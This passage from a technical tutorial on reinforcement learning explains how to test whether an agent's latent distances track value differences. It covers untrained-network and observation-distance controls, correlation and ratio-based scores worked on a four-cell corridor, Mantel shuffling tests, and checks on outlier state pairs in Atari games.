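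The source of the values matters as much. Predicted values are available for any agent and show how the encoder and the value head fit together, but the predictions can fit the latent states closely even when they are badly wrong. Exact values relate the latent distances to the environment itself, but they can be computed only if the environment is small enough to solve. When one agent predicts values less accurately than another, using exact values also keeps that error from being mistaken for a difference between their encoders. Halvagal and colleagues found such a gap in their maze, where the DQN's values were more accurate than the PPO agent's.

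An observed return is the sum of the discounted rewards that followed a state, so the value head's errors don't affect it, but chance does. If two states have the same value and their returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the expected absolute difference between one return from each is 1.13, so the states will look far apart in value. Averaging 100 returns from each state reduces this difference to 0.11 but requires a simulator that can restart from a chosen state. Returns also depend on the policy that produced them, including any random exploration.

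### An untrained network of the same design

A correlation of 0.5 between latent distances and value differences in a trained network does not show that training produced it. A layer with random weights mixes its inputs but tends to keep similar inputs similar. Todorov and Sabatelli cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a mathematical result that random projections approximately preserve distances with high probability. If nearby inputs already have similar values, latent distances in an untrained network will also correlate with value differences. Albers and colleagues call any grouping before training incidental, because it comes from their input encoding and the random starting weights.

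Cui and colleagues made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained image classifier, then compared how each network's first layer arranged the same 20 images. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement, the two random networks scored 0.99, although they had nothing useful in common except the images. A trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images scored only 0.95.

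The control is to run the same states through several untrained copies of the network, each with different random weights. The value differences should still come from the trained agent, because an untrained head's predictions are arbitrary. The difference between the trained and untrained scores can then be credited to training. Shuffling the values among the states cannot replace this control, because distances in an untrained network may also agree with the value differences more than chance would produce.

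A study of simulated robot arms shows how easy it is to go wrong here. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021), McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues trained two groups of agents to pick up an object. One group received camera images. The other received short codes from a variational autoencoder, a separate network already trained to compress and reconstruct such images. In both groups, the policy and the value function shared a hidden layer of 64 units.

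After training, they recorded this layer during three successful episodes, reduced the 64 numbers to three principal components (the directions in which the data vary most) and coloured each point by its reward. In both groups, states with similar rewards lay near each other. When they repeated the procedure with untrained networks, the one that received images showed no such arrangement, but the one that received codes had a similar level of structure to the trained networks. This result held for four ways of choosing the random weights.

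For the agents that received codes, the picture therefore cannot show what reinforcement learning added, because the structure was already in their inputs. The contrast between trained and untrained networks is better evidence for the agents that received images, but it is still limited because McInroe and colleagues judged the plots by eye and coloured them by reward. Reward differs from value. In the corridor, for example, cells 1 and 2 both give a reward of 0 but have different values. The reward in the robot task also rose as the gripper approached the object, so a smooth path through an episode could look as if it were arranged by reward simply because it was smooth.

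### Distances between observations

The second control measures how much of the agreement the observations could supply without any encoder. One computes the distance $d_o$ between the raw observations of each pair and removes its contribution. Cui and colleagues do this by regression, fitting latent distance as a multiple of input distance and keeping what is left over:

$$d_z(i,j) = \alpha\, d_o(i,j) + e(i,j)$$

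They apply the correction to both networks they are comparing. The equivalent here is to correct both the latent distances and the value differences, then correlate what remains. If each fit also includes a constant, the result is the partial correlation:

$$r_{zv \cdot o} = \frac{r_{zv} - r_{zo}\, r_{vo}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{zo}^2)(1 - r_{vo}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{zv}$ is the value correlation, and $r_{zo}$ and $r_{vo}$ are the correlations of observation distance with latent distance and with value difference. If these are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the partial correlation is only 0.04, so nearly all the apparent agreement could come from the inputs.

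Cui and colleagues found that adding curved terms to the fit made little difference, and that the correction mattered most in early layers. They tested whether distance tables could be used to distinguish 50 pairs of separately trained classifiers from pairs of random networks. When the comparison networks were made random with noise, the uncorrected method recognised 18% of the trained pairs in the first block of layers, and the corrected one recognised all of them. From the third block on, both mostly failed.

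Pixel distance can also be a weak control. Whitney and colleagues describe an agent, drawn as a dot, that moves along a line. Two images of it differ by exactly the same amount, pixel by pixel, whether its positions are 1 unit or 100 units apart. Correcting for pixel distance would therefore remove almost none of the effect of position. Where the simulator provides positions and speeds, one should repeat the correction using distances between those.

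A useful encoder can have a low partial correlation. If the observations are already well arranged for the task, the encoder may be useful because it preserves that arrangement, which the correction removes. A more direct way to test whether the encoder has added anything is to try learning the task from the raw inputs with a simple method. *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* did this on five tasks. Linear Q-learning on the raw state features did not reach the required performance in the allotted episodes on any of them, but it could learn from the modified DQN's latent states, so the encoder had evidently added something in those tasks.

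### Agreement learned without reward

Training can make latent distances agree with value differences without teaching the network anything about reward. Whitney and colleagues' encoder learned from random movements of the arm and never received a reward. Given an image and a short sequence of actions, it had to keep the information needed to predict the resulting state and discard as much else as possible.

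They then made two-dimensional maps of the 10,000 states from three kinds of data: the encoder's latent states; the arm's joint angles, positions and velocities; and the raw pixels. They coloured each point by its value under a nearly optimal policy they had trained separately. Neighbouring points had the most similar values in the map of latent states. The map of joint data had some regions of similar value and many mixed ones, and the map of pixels showed no simple relationship with value.

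States with similar futures often have similar values. If each action leads to the same next states from either of two states, only the immediate rewards can differ, so the two values differ by at most the range of the rewards. Whitney and colleagues point out that this bound is not guaranteed when the next states are merely similar, though they still expect similar values in many tasks.

The maps come from t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbours together but distorts longer distances, so they support a claim about nearby states but not about the value correlation over all pairs. Even so, the result shows that grouping states by value is not enough to establish that a network has learned which outcomes bring reward, because the grouping may reflect the environment's dynamics. To check for this, one can train an encoder of the same design to predict future states without rewards and compare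 its score with the agent's.

### Time between states in an episode

Observations and values usually change little from one step to the next. McInroe and colleagues, building on the observation that states close together in time tend to share information, trained encoders to learn temporally consistent representations by predicting latent states several steps ahead. The distance between consecutive latent states was smaller and steadier than with other methods. Within an episode, latent distances from such an encoder could correlate highly with value differences merely because the latent states drift steadily while the value rises.

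The corridor agent that starts in cell 2 is an extreme case. The latent distance between any two cells on its path is exactly the number of steps between them, so the correlation of 0.996 cannot distinguish an encoder that tracks value from one that only counts steps. Acrobot comes close to this in practice, since a single episode in Todorov and Sabatelli's plots moves fairly steadily from low-value to high-value latent states. In Freeway, the agent repeatedly returns to the same parts of the latent space as it waits and crosses, so time and value are easier to separate.

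One control is to compare only pairs of states separated by the same number of steps, and check whether pairs with larger value differences also have larger latent distances. Pairs from different episodes are also useful if the episodes start in different places. If every episode starts in the same state and follows the same route, the step number still predicts the value. Correcting for time can go too far in tasks with a single reward at the end, because the value is then itself a measure of the time remaining. Random starts help here too, because the time since the start no longer determines the time left. Echchahed and Castro suggest examining the Q-values, actions and time steps of a latent state's nearest neighbours. Neighbours with similar values but very different time steps are good evidence that the latent space encodes more than time.

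### Several training seeds and held-out states

The random seed sets a network's starting weights and influences which experiences the agent collects. A result from one seed may be an accident of that run, even if it is based on 499,500 pairs, because all the pairs come from the same network. Todorov and Sabatelli trained ten agents for each setting, and McInroe and colleagues used encoders from five seeds in their work on temporal consistency. The useful figure is the spread across seeds of scores computed on the same states. Averaging the latent states themselves would not be meaningful, because unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in another.

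Finally, a network that has memorised its training observations could arrange them tidily but fail to do the same for new ones. To test for this, the investigator has to keep something out of training, such as a set of levels, colours or starting regions. Recording new episodes is not enough if the agent starts in the same place and passes through the same states again. Albers and colleagues included a feature that had no effect on rewards or movement, then measured how often trained agents still chose the best action when its values were drawn from ranges up to 1,000 times as wide as in training. One can compute the value correlation on the same kind of sample, and a large drop from the training states would show that the arrangement does not extend to unfamiliar observations.

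### What to report

A reader needs the following details to repeat the comparison and to judge what caused the result:

- the environment, the training algorithm, the discount factor and any clipping of rewards
- the policy that supplied the states, where its episodes started, and the numbers of episodes, states and pairs
- the layer, its width and effective rank, whether the activations come from before or after the ReLU, and the results for the other layers
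- the distance, with any centring or standardising
- whether the values are maxima over actions or action by action, and whether they are predictions, exact values or observed returns, with the policy they refer to
- the scores of several untrained networks on the same states and values
- the correlations of observation distance with latent distance and with value difference, and the score after correcting for it
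- the share of pairs from the same episode, and the score at a fixed number of steps apart
- the score for each training seed
- what the investigator held out of training, and the score on it
- which of these choices the investigator made before seeing any results

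## Turning pairs of states into a score

A sample of 1,000 states gives 499,500 pairs, each with a latent distance and a value difference. To compare encoders, researchers condense these measurements into summary scores. Albers and colleagues use a correlation, while Wang and colleagues use two scores built from ratios, called complexity reduction and diversity. An encoder can do well on one of these scores and badly on another.

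### The value correlation

The value correlation is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

$$r_{zv} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(d_z(i,j)-\bar d_z\right)\left(d_v(i,j)-\bar d_v\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}\left(d_z(i,j)-\bar d_z\right)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}\left(d_v(i,j)-\bar d_v\right)^2}}$$

Each sum includes every pair of states once, and the bars denote averages over all pairs. A pair adds to the numerator if it is above average on both measures or below average on both, and subtracts from it if it is above average on one and below average on the other. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. Albers and colleagues' version, $r_{Q^*}$, uses the same formula but replaces $d_v$ with $d_Q$, the largest gap between the two states' exact Q-values for any one action.

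A correlation of 1 means that the pairs lie on a rising straight line, but the line need not pass through the origin, so states of equal value could still be some distance apart in latent space.

Albers and colleagues tracked $r_{Q^*}$ while a small DQN with 50 hidden units learned a 3-by-3 grid world. The score stayed level at first, then rose in steps, and ended near 1 as the agent converged to the best policy. This DQN computed its training targets from an older copy of its weights, which was updated every 50 episodes. Each update lets information about the reward reach states one move further from the goal, which helps to explain why the score rose in steps. Among networks large enough to learn the task, those with fewer hidden units tended to end with a higher $r_{Q^*}$, though the tendency was weak. Albers and colleagues argue that a small network has to group states by Q-value in its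 hidden layer, because otherwise its output layer could not produce the right Q-values.

### Complexity reduction

Wang and colleagues wanted to measure how much of the value computation the encoder has already done. They started from a known result about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. Adding a value head with Lipschitz constant $L$ to an encoder gives a complexity of at most $L$ times the encoder's. A small $L$ therefore suggests that the head has a simple function to learn.

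One could estimate $L$ by taking the largest ratio of value difference to latent distance in a sample. Wang and colleagues take the average ratio instead:

$$L_{\text{rep}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{d_v(i,j)}{d_z(i,j)}, \qquad \text{complexity reduction} = 1-\frac{L_{\text{rep}}}{L_{\max}}$$

$N$ is the number of states, so there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. $L_{\max}$ is the largest $L_{\text{rep}}$ of any encoder in the study at any point in training. The encoder with the largest average ratio scores 0, and the score approaches 1 as the average ratio approaches 0.

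The paper gives two reasons for averaging the ratios instead of taking the maximum. First, the maximum depends on a single pair of states, so if one pair has a large ratio, an encoder that simplifies the value function almost everywhere can get the same maximum as one that simplifies it nowhere. Second, in the paper's experiments, the average differed more between encoders and correlated better with how well they transferred to new tasks. Because transfer results influenced the score's design, the score is a less independent predictor of transfer. Averaging also loses the theoretical guarantee, which holds only for the largest ratio.

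### Diversity

An encoder specialised for one value function may place all states of similar value close together, which could make it less useful for a different task. Diversity is meant to detect this:

$$\text{diversity} = 1-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\min\!\left(\frac{d_v(i,j)/\max d_v}{d_z(i,j)/\max d_z+0.01},\;1\right)$$

Dividing the value differences and the latent distances by their respective maximums in the sample puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.01 prevents division by zero. The minimum caps each term at 1, so a few pairs with very small latent distances cannot dominate the average. A pair of states with similar values but a large latent distance has a term close to 0, which raises the diversity. When the two scaled distances are about equal, the term is close to 1 and lowers the diversity.

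The double sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, and also compares each state with itself.

### Two encoders for the corridor

The four-cell corridor, with values 0.9, 1, 0.9 and 0.81 at positions −1, 0, 1 and 2, is small enough to score by hand. The position encoder outputs the cell's position $p$, and the value encoder outputs ten times the cell's value. A head can predict every value exactly from either output, by computing $0.9^{|p|}$ from the position encoder's output or dividing the value encoder's output by 10. All actions in a cell have the same Q-value, so $d_Q$ and $d_v$ are equal.

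| Cells | Value difference | Latent distance, position encoder | Ratio | Latent distance, value encoder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| −1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| −1 and 2 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.095 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

These pairs give the following scores:

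| Score | Position encoder | Value encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Value correlation | −0.04 | 1 |
| Average ratio | 0.069 | 0.1 (five pairs) |
| Largest ratio | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Diversity | 0.44 | 0.39 |

For the position encoder, the average latent distance is 1.67 and the average value difference is 0.095. Cells −1 and 1 are 0.33 further apart than average in latent space, but their value difference is 0.095 below average. Cells 0 and 2 are also 0.33 further apart than average, and their value difference is 0.095 above average. The contributions of these two pairs to the numerator cancel exactly, and the other four pairs contribute very little.

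The value correlation can therefore be near zero even when the values are perfect. The position encoder discards nothing, but it arranges the cells by position, and value rises and then falls along this corridor. The value encoder scores 1 because it discards the difference between cells −1 and 1. The two encoders also have the same largest ratio, which illustrates Wang and colleagues' complaint that the maximum can fail to distinguish between encoders.

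Trained networks can similarly have latent states that contain information their distances don't reflect. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) studies world models, networks that predict how their own latent states will change. For each task, it measures the rank correlation between latent distance and the distance between true task states over 1.12 million pairs of video frames. Extra training made the true state highly recoverable from the latent state, but on one task the correlation rose only from 0.00 to 0.03.

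### How scale affects complexity reduction

The value encoder needs a much simpler head, but the position encoder gets the higher complexity reduction because its average ratio is lower. This ranking depends on the arbitrary factor of ten. If the value encoder output 100 times the value instead, its ratios would fall to 0.01 and the ranking would reverse. A value head can compensate for such a rescaling without changing any prediction.

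Dividing each encoder's latent distances by their average removes the effect of overall scale. The average ratios are then 0.115 for the position encoder and 0.095 for the value encoder, regardless of the value encoder's scale factor. This correction does not help if some units grow more than others.

Normalising by $L_{\max}$ also makes an encoder's score depend on which other encoders are in the study. If a study contained only these two encoders, $L_{\max}$ would be 0.1, and their complexity reductions would be 0.31 and 0. Adding a poor encoder with an average ratio of 1 would raise them to 0.93 and 0.90. Complexity reductions from different studies therefore cannot be compared, and researchers should publish the raw $L_{\text{rep}}$ as well.

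Wang and colleagues did so for Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, on three Atari games:

| Game | Average ratio, random encoder | Average ratio, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 6.908 | 0.228 |
| Breakout | 6.034 | 0.229 |
| Freeway | 4.178 | 0.029 |

Training reduced the ratio by a factor of between 26 and 144. We cannot tell from the ratios alone how much of this came from a better arrangement of states and how much from larger activations or a different spread of values. The score also depends on the normalisation. Dividing by the largest of the six figures in the table would give the random Freeway encoder a complexity reduction of 0.40, while dividing by the largest Freeway figure would give it 0.

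Pairs with identical latent states need a rule too, since their ratio is zero divided by zero. Leaving out the merged pair gives the value encoder an average of 0.1, and counting it as zero gives 0.083. The problem also arises outside toy examples. Wang and colleagues scored their maze encoders on 1,000 transitions collected by a random policy, but the maze has only 173 cells, so at least 2,405 of the 499,500 pairs must compare a cell with itself.

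### Zero terms in diversity

The diversity score includes pairs that match a state with itself. The value difference in each of these pairs is 0, so its term is 0, which raises the score. These pairs make up $N$ of the $N^2$ terms. They add at most 0.001 to the score with 1,000 states, but up to 0.25 with four. Leaving them out reduces the position encoder's diversity from 0.44 to 0.26 and the value encoder's from 0.39 to 0.18.

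Most of the value encoder's remaining 0.18 comes from cells −1 and 1, the pair it merges. Their value difference and latent distance are both 0, so their term is $0/0.01 = 0$. The term is also 0 for the position encoder, which keeps these cells far apart. Near-duplicates in a larger sample have terms close to 0, because the 0.01 makes up most of the denominator when both scaled distances are much smaller than 0.01. Investigators can separately report how many pairs have almost no latent distance.

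An encoder can also have high diversity without having learned any relation between states. Suppose an encoder gives each cell its own unit, which outputs 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. This encoder is a lookup table, so what the head learns about one cell does not help it make predictions for another. Its diversity is 0.63, higher than that of either other encoder. Its value correlation is undefined because all latent distances are equal.

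Diversity is unaffected by overall scale, but it depends on the largest distances in the sample. One state with unusually large activations increases $\max d_z$, which makes all the pairs that don't include it look closer together and tends to lower the score.

Wang and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between diversity and complexity reduction across their encoders. This is partly due to the formulas. Without the cap, the 0.01 and the self-comparisons, diversity would be

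$$1 - L_{\text{rep}} \times \frac{\max d_z}{\max d_v}$$

so a lower average ratio tends to raise both. Agreement between the two scores is weaker evidence than agreement between two independently designed measures would be.

### Curved relations and rank correlation

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, so it can give a misleading score when the relation is curved. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), for example, describes a planner that used latent distance to estimate how far it was from its goal, so latent distance needed to increase with true distance. The paper checked this on all 7,140 pairs of 120 recorded positions.

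| True distance | Pairs | Average latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 648 | 15.92 | 0.668 |
| 20–40 | 1,288 | 18.52 | 0.182 |
| 60–80 | 1,329 | 20.04 | 0.104 |
| 100–120 | 733 | 20.68 | −0.029 |
| 150–300 | 283 | 19.93 | falling |

The paper compared latent distance with physical distance. The correlation over all pairs was a moderate 0.426, but the relation varied with distance. Latent distance was a useful guide to physical distance at short range, almost constant at medium range and slightly misleading beyond about 120 units. Narrowing the range of distances lowers a correlation by itself, but this cannot explain the drop between the first four bands in the table, since they are equally wide. The same pattern could arise with value differences.

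Spearman's rank correlation handles some curved relationships better than Pearson correlation does. It ranks the latent distances and the value differences separately, from smallest to largest, then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. For example, five pairs might have latent distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and value differences of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.9. Their Pearson correlation is 0.73 because the last pair is far from the straight line through the other four. Their rank correlation is 1 because both measures put the pairs in the same order.

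Using ranks helps only when latent distance keeps rising with value difference. It would not correct for a relation that turns downwards at long range, and the position encoder in the corridor still has a rank correlation of −0.25. It is best to plot the pairs, or at least tabulate the average latent distance for several bands of value difference, before choosing either coefficient.

Ties are common in small environments, where many pairs have the same value difference. They matter most when the goal is to find which of several quantities best explains the latent distances. For example, the difference in immediate reward may be 0 for most pairs and 1 for the rest, while the difference in value has many levels. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, studied the equivalent problem in neuroscience, where researchers compare tables of distances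 between patterns of brain activity. In simulated data from 12 subjects viewing 92 images, two crude explanations with many ties had higher Spearman coefficients than the true one.

Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's $\tau_A$ in such cases, and in their simulation the true explanation scored highest on it. Computing it means checking, for every two pairs of states, whether the pair with the larger latent distance also has the larger value difference. $\tau_A$ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. Ties count as neither, so an explanation with many ties cannot reach 1. A direct count is slow, because 499,500 pairs of states need about 125 billion comparisons.

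### Why pairs that share a state are not independent

The usual significance test for a correlation assumes that each data point is independent. With 499,500 independent points, a correlation of only 0.003 would be significant at the 5% level. But these points are not independent, because they come from 1,000 states and each state appears in 999 pairs. If one latent state moves, all 999 of its distances can change together. Also, if state A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

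The effect is large. Suppose that each state has a single latent number and a value, drawn independently from normal distributions. The true correlation between latent distance and value difference is then 0, but the correlation measured in samples of 1,000 states has a standard deviation of about 0.014 across samples. The usual formula gives 0.0014, a tenth of that.

Measurement error makes the dependence worse. If the investigator estimates values from observed returns, an error in one state's estimate enters all the pairs containing that state. Random errors also make value differences too large on average, since two states with equal values will rarely have equal estimates. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) deals with both problems in brain recordings, using a similarity measure that accounts for the shared errors and distances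 that noise does not inflate. To apply the second idea to returns, one makes two separate estimates of each state's value, $V_1$ and $V_2$, from different episodes, and computes

$$\left(V_1(s_i)-V_1(s_j)\right)\left(V_2(s_i)-V_2(s_j)\right)$$

The errors in the two factors are independent, so on average the product equals the squared true difference. Individual products vary more and can be negative. Latent states do not need this correction if the network always gives the same output for the same observation.

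### Shuffling the state labels

The Mantel test avoids the assumption of independent pairs by shuffling whole states. Nathan Mantel introduced it in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. For latent distances and value differences, it works as follows:

1. Make a table of latent distances and a table of value differences, with the states in the same order in both.
2. Compute the correlation between the two tables, using only the entries below the diagonal so that each pair counts once.
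3. Shuffle the values among the states and recompute the value differences. This is the same as putting the rows and columns of the value table into a new random order, with the same order for both.
4. Compute the correlation between the original latent distances and the new value differences.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The default in the software library scikit-bio's *skbio.stats.distance.mantel* is 999.
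6. Find the share of these correlations that are at least as large as the original one. This share is the p-value. To test for negative correlations as well, compare absolute values.

Including the original order as one of the shuffles prevents a p-value of exactly zero. The test also works with Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient.

Shuffling states rather than individual table entries is important because each value still affects $N-1$ pairs after step 3, so the shuffled tables have the same kind of dependence as the original. Shuffling the entries separately would destroy that dependence, and the correlations would vary too little.

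With few states, even a perfect score may not be significant. Of the corridor's 24 possible orders, two give the value encoder a correlation of 1: the original and the one that swaps cells −1 and 1, which have equal values. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083. *Mantel Test* (Bakker, 2026) gives an ecological example with six plots of land in two groups of three. The correlation is 0.94, but the p-value is 0.1 because 72 of the 720 possible orders keep the same two groups together. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven items, and their software requires 20.

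### When the shuffling test misleads

The test assumes that, if latent states and values were unrelated, every order of the values would be equally plausible. This assumption is false for consecutive states from an episode, where both the latent state and the value usually change gradually.

In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) measured the resulting error in simulations. They generated two variables independently at the same 50 or 200 locations, but made each vary smoothly across space. A test at the 5% level should give false positives in about 5% of such data sets. With the smoothest variables, the rate was 25% to 40% for 50 locations and up to 55% for 200. Shuffling breaks any link between the variables, but it also destroys the smoothness of the shuffled one. The test then compares a correlation between two smooth variables with correlations in which only one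 is smooth, and these vary much less.

Guillot and Rousset also tried correcting for the distance between locations with four versions of the partial Mantel test, which applies the same shuffling to a partial correlation. All four still gave far too many false positives. An investigator should therefore not rely on this test when correcting the value correlation for observation distance or time.

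Drawing one state from each of many independently started episodes avoids dependence between successive states. If the investigator needs whole episodes, they can shift the sequence of values by a random number of steps and wrap the end round to the beginning, which keeps most of the sequence's smoothness. Guillot and Rousset suggest such shifts for data on a regular grid, and time steps form one. Shifts are less suitable when the value rises steadily through an episode, because wrapping creates a sudden drop. The investigator can then exchange complete value sequences between episodes of equal length, which keeps each value at its original time step.

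Even a valid p-value is of limited use. The agent computes its predicted values from the latent states, so the two are almost certainly related, and with enough states even a tiny correlation will be significant. The size of the correlation, and how far it exceeds an untrained network's score, are more informative.

Shuffling labels cannot test that difference between trained and untrained networks. Nili and colleagues point out that shuffling simulates the case where neither candidate is related to the reference, but the hypothesis to test is that both are equally related to it. For comparisons between brains, they prefer a signed-rank test across at least 12 subjects. With reinforcement learning agents, training seeds can serve as the subjects. The test subtracts the untrained score from the trained score for each seed, ranks the differences by absolute size, and checks whether the positive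 differences have a higher rank total than the negative ones.

With fewer seeds, one can resample the states with replacement and recompute the difference each time, leaving out pairs that contain two copies of the same state. This bootstrap measures how much the result depends on the sample of states, though Nili and colleagues warn that its basic form is slightly optimistic. It does not measure how much the result would change with a newly trained agent.

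## Examining the pairs that break the pattern

A summary score does not show which states produced it. To find out, an investigator can pick the pairs that deviate most from the overall pattern, look at their observations, and let the agent play on from each state. This helps distinguish the agent's mistakes from sharp differences in value that exist in the task.

### Finding and checking the pairs

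To find pairs that are near in latent space but far in value, one can take the tenth of pairs with the largest value differences and sort them by latent distance, smallest first. This works better than sorting all pairs by the ratio of value difference to latent distance, which puts near-duplicates at the top because even a trivial value difference gives a large ratio when the latent distance is almost zero. For pairs that are far apart in latent space but near in value, one can take the tenth with the smallest value differences and put the largest latent distances first. A single state with unusual activations can fill the top of that list, because it forms a pair with every other state. Listing each state only once, in its most extreme pair, prevents this.

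The investigator next runs the agent from both states of a pair, restoring the simulator to each state, including its recent frames, switching exploration off, and recording the discounted return. The rewards need the same clipping as in training. If the game has random elements, each state needs many runs. If returns have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages of 100 runs each has a standard error of 0.14, which is small enough to confirm a predicted gap of 0.5 but not one of 0.1.

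| Pair | Returns differ | Returns are similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Near in latent space, far in predicted value** | There is a real boundary between the states. | At least one prediction is unreliable. |
| **Far in latent space, near in predicted value** | The encoder separates the states, but the value head has not learned what the difference is worth. | The difference is either a useful distinction or an irrelevant feature. |

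Even for a good agent, the returns will usually differ by less than the predicted values, because choosing the pairs with the largest predicted gaps favours those whose prediction errors happen to widen the gap. A fair comparison uses pairs with equally large predicted gaps but ordinary latent distances.

Sorting by predicted values can also miss a serious mistake. If the encoder gives almost the same latent state to two states with very different true values, the value head will usually predict similar values for both, and the pair will look correctly grouped. Running the agent from some of the pairs that are close on both measures can help reveal such mistakes.

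### Nearby latent states with very different values

In Pong, a difference of a few pixels can determine whether the agent returns the ball or loses a point. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) gives a similar example from Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers. The submarine refills its oxygen if it surfaces with a diver on board and loses a life if it surfaces without one, but only a few pixels show whether it has a diver.

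*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar jump in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The paper's plot of value against the car's position and speed has smooth regions separated by abrupt changes. A car with just enough speed reaches the top, while a slightly slower one has to roll back and try again.

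They measure how much a value function changes from one step to the next by its expected variation:

$$\rho(V) = \sum_{s} \left| V(s) - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] \right|$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under the agent's policy, and a smooth value function has a small $\rho$. In the four-cell corridor, cells −1, 0, 1 and 2 have values 0.9, 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so $\rho$ is $0.1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.09 = 1.29$. Cell 0 contributes the 1 because the episode ends there and the value drops to zero. $\rho$ measures smoothness between states that are close in time, which may look very different. Lyle and colleagues give the example of a door between two levels of a video game, where the last frame of one level and the first frame of the next are one step apart.

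An investigator can check whether a jump in predicted value is real by changing the observation gradually. In Pong, this could mean moving the ball one pixel at a time between its two positions and plotting the predicted value and the average return at each step. If both jump in the same place, the boundary is real. If only the prediction jumps, the value head is unreliable there. If both jump in different places, the agent has detected the boundary but misplaced it. Even at a real boundary, predictions for new states nearby may be unreliable, because the value head is so steep there.

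### Why value-based training can produce uneven predictions

Lyle and colleagues argue that unreliable predictions are partly a result of temporal-difference (TD) learning, the method of training on targets that contain the agent's own predictions, as a DQN does. They first analyse a table of values under a fixed policy. Any error in the table is a sum of patterns, each of which the policy multiplies by a number $\lambda$ in one step. A pattern with $\lambda = 1$ is the same in every state, and a pattern with $\lambda = -1$ changes sign at every step. After training for time $t$, the fraction of each pattern's error that remains is

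$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant pattern shrinks at a rate of 0.01 and the alternating pattern at a rate of 1.99, which is 199 times as fast. If the agent trained on complete observed returns instead, every pattern would shrink at a rate of 1. TD learning therefore fits sharp local changes early and the overall level late. This happens because each target is computed from the next state's prediction. If every prediction is too high by 1, each target is too high by 0.99, so the training error is 0.01.

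An error shared by all states cancels out when one value is subtracted from another. But if the agent rarely moves between two parts of the environment, each part can keep its own error for a long time, and value differences between states in different parts will be unreliable. An investigator therefore has reason to run the agent from both states in such a pair before trusting their predicted values.

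Neural networks make this more complicated because training on one state also changes their predictions for other states. In a small experiment, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on rapidly oscillating functions and then on a value function that had both smooth stretches and jumps. The networks interpolated badly between the training states, so the earlier training on oscillating functions had a lasting effect.

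They also measured how widely each update spreads. For each transition in a sample, they took one training step from the same starting weights and recorded how the predicted values of all the sampled states changed. These changes form a matrix, whose approximate rank they call the update rank. A lookup table has full rank, since each update affects only one state, while a network with a single adjustable weight has rank 1. DQNs trained on Atari games with frequent rewards developed matrices resembling a lookup table's, and their updates spread less between states than before training. In training without rewards, the rank stayed low.

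Lyle and colleagues found a partial remedy called distillation, which trains a new network to copy the finished agent's outputs. The new network is never trained on the unstable early targets. On Atari games, its actions changed less than the original agent's when the researchers added noise to the screen. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, copies of PPO agents did at least as well as the originals on unfamiliar levels, and clearly better in several games.

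The same kind of update can test a single pair. The investigator copies the network, trains the copy for one step on the first state and measures how much the second state's value changes. If the two states lie on opposite sides of a real boundary but the update moves both values in the same direction, correcting one prediction may make the other worse.

### Distant latent states with similar values

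Lyle and colleagues' results also suggest why a trained DQN might place states of equal value far apart in latent space. With a frozen encoder and a linear value head without a constant term, training on one state changes another's value in proportion to the dot product of their latent vectors. For that change to be small, the vectors must be nearly at right angles, even if the states have the same value. Update rank also reflects changes to the encoder, so it cannot replace measuring latent distances.

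Some of these separations are useful. In Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, two states may have similar values even though the ball is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent has to distinguish them to move the paddle to the ball.

Other separations come from features that the agent should have ignored. Zahavy and colleagues found a likely case in Seaquest, where the score appears on the screen. When the score went from three digits to four between consecutive frames, the state moved far across their map of latent states. They suggest encouraging the network to merge groups that differ only in the number of digits. This example doesn't isolate the effect of the extra digit, because the event that earned the points also changed the screen. A cleaner test would be to paint a four-digit score onto the earlier frame and measure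 how far its latent state moves.

The score may matter more in Breakout. After the player clears the first screen of bricks, the game presents another that differs only in the score. Each screen is worth 448 points, and the best agents of the time scored around 450 out of a possible 896. Maps of influential pixels showed that the DQN's predictions depended on the score display. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that this dependence prevented the agent from applying what it had learned to the second screen, and proposed testing this by training an agent without those pixels.

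An edit to the observation should change only the suspected feature, and the experimenter should check that this feature doesn't affect rewards or what happens next.

### Maps of latent states coloured by value

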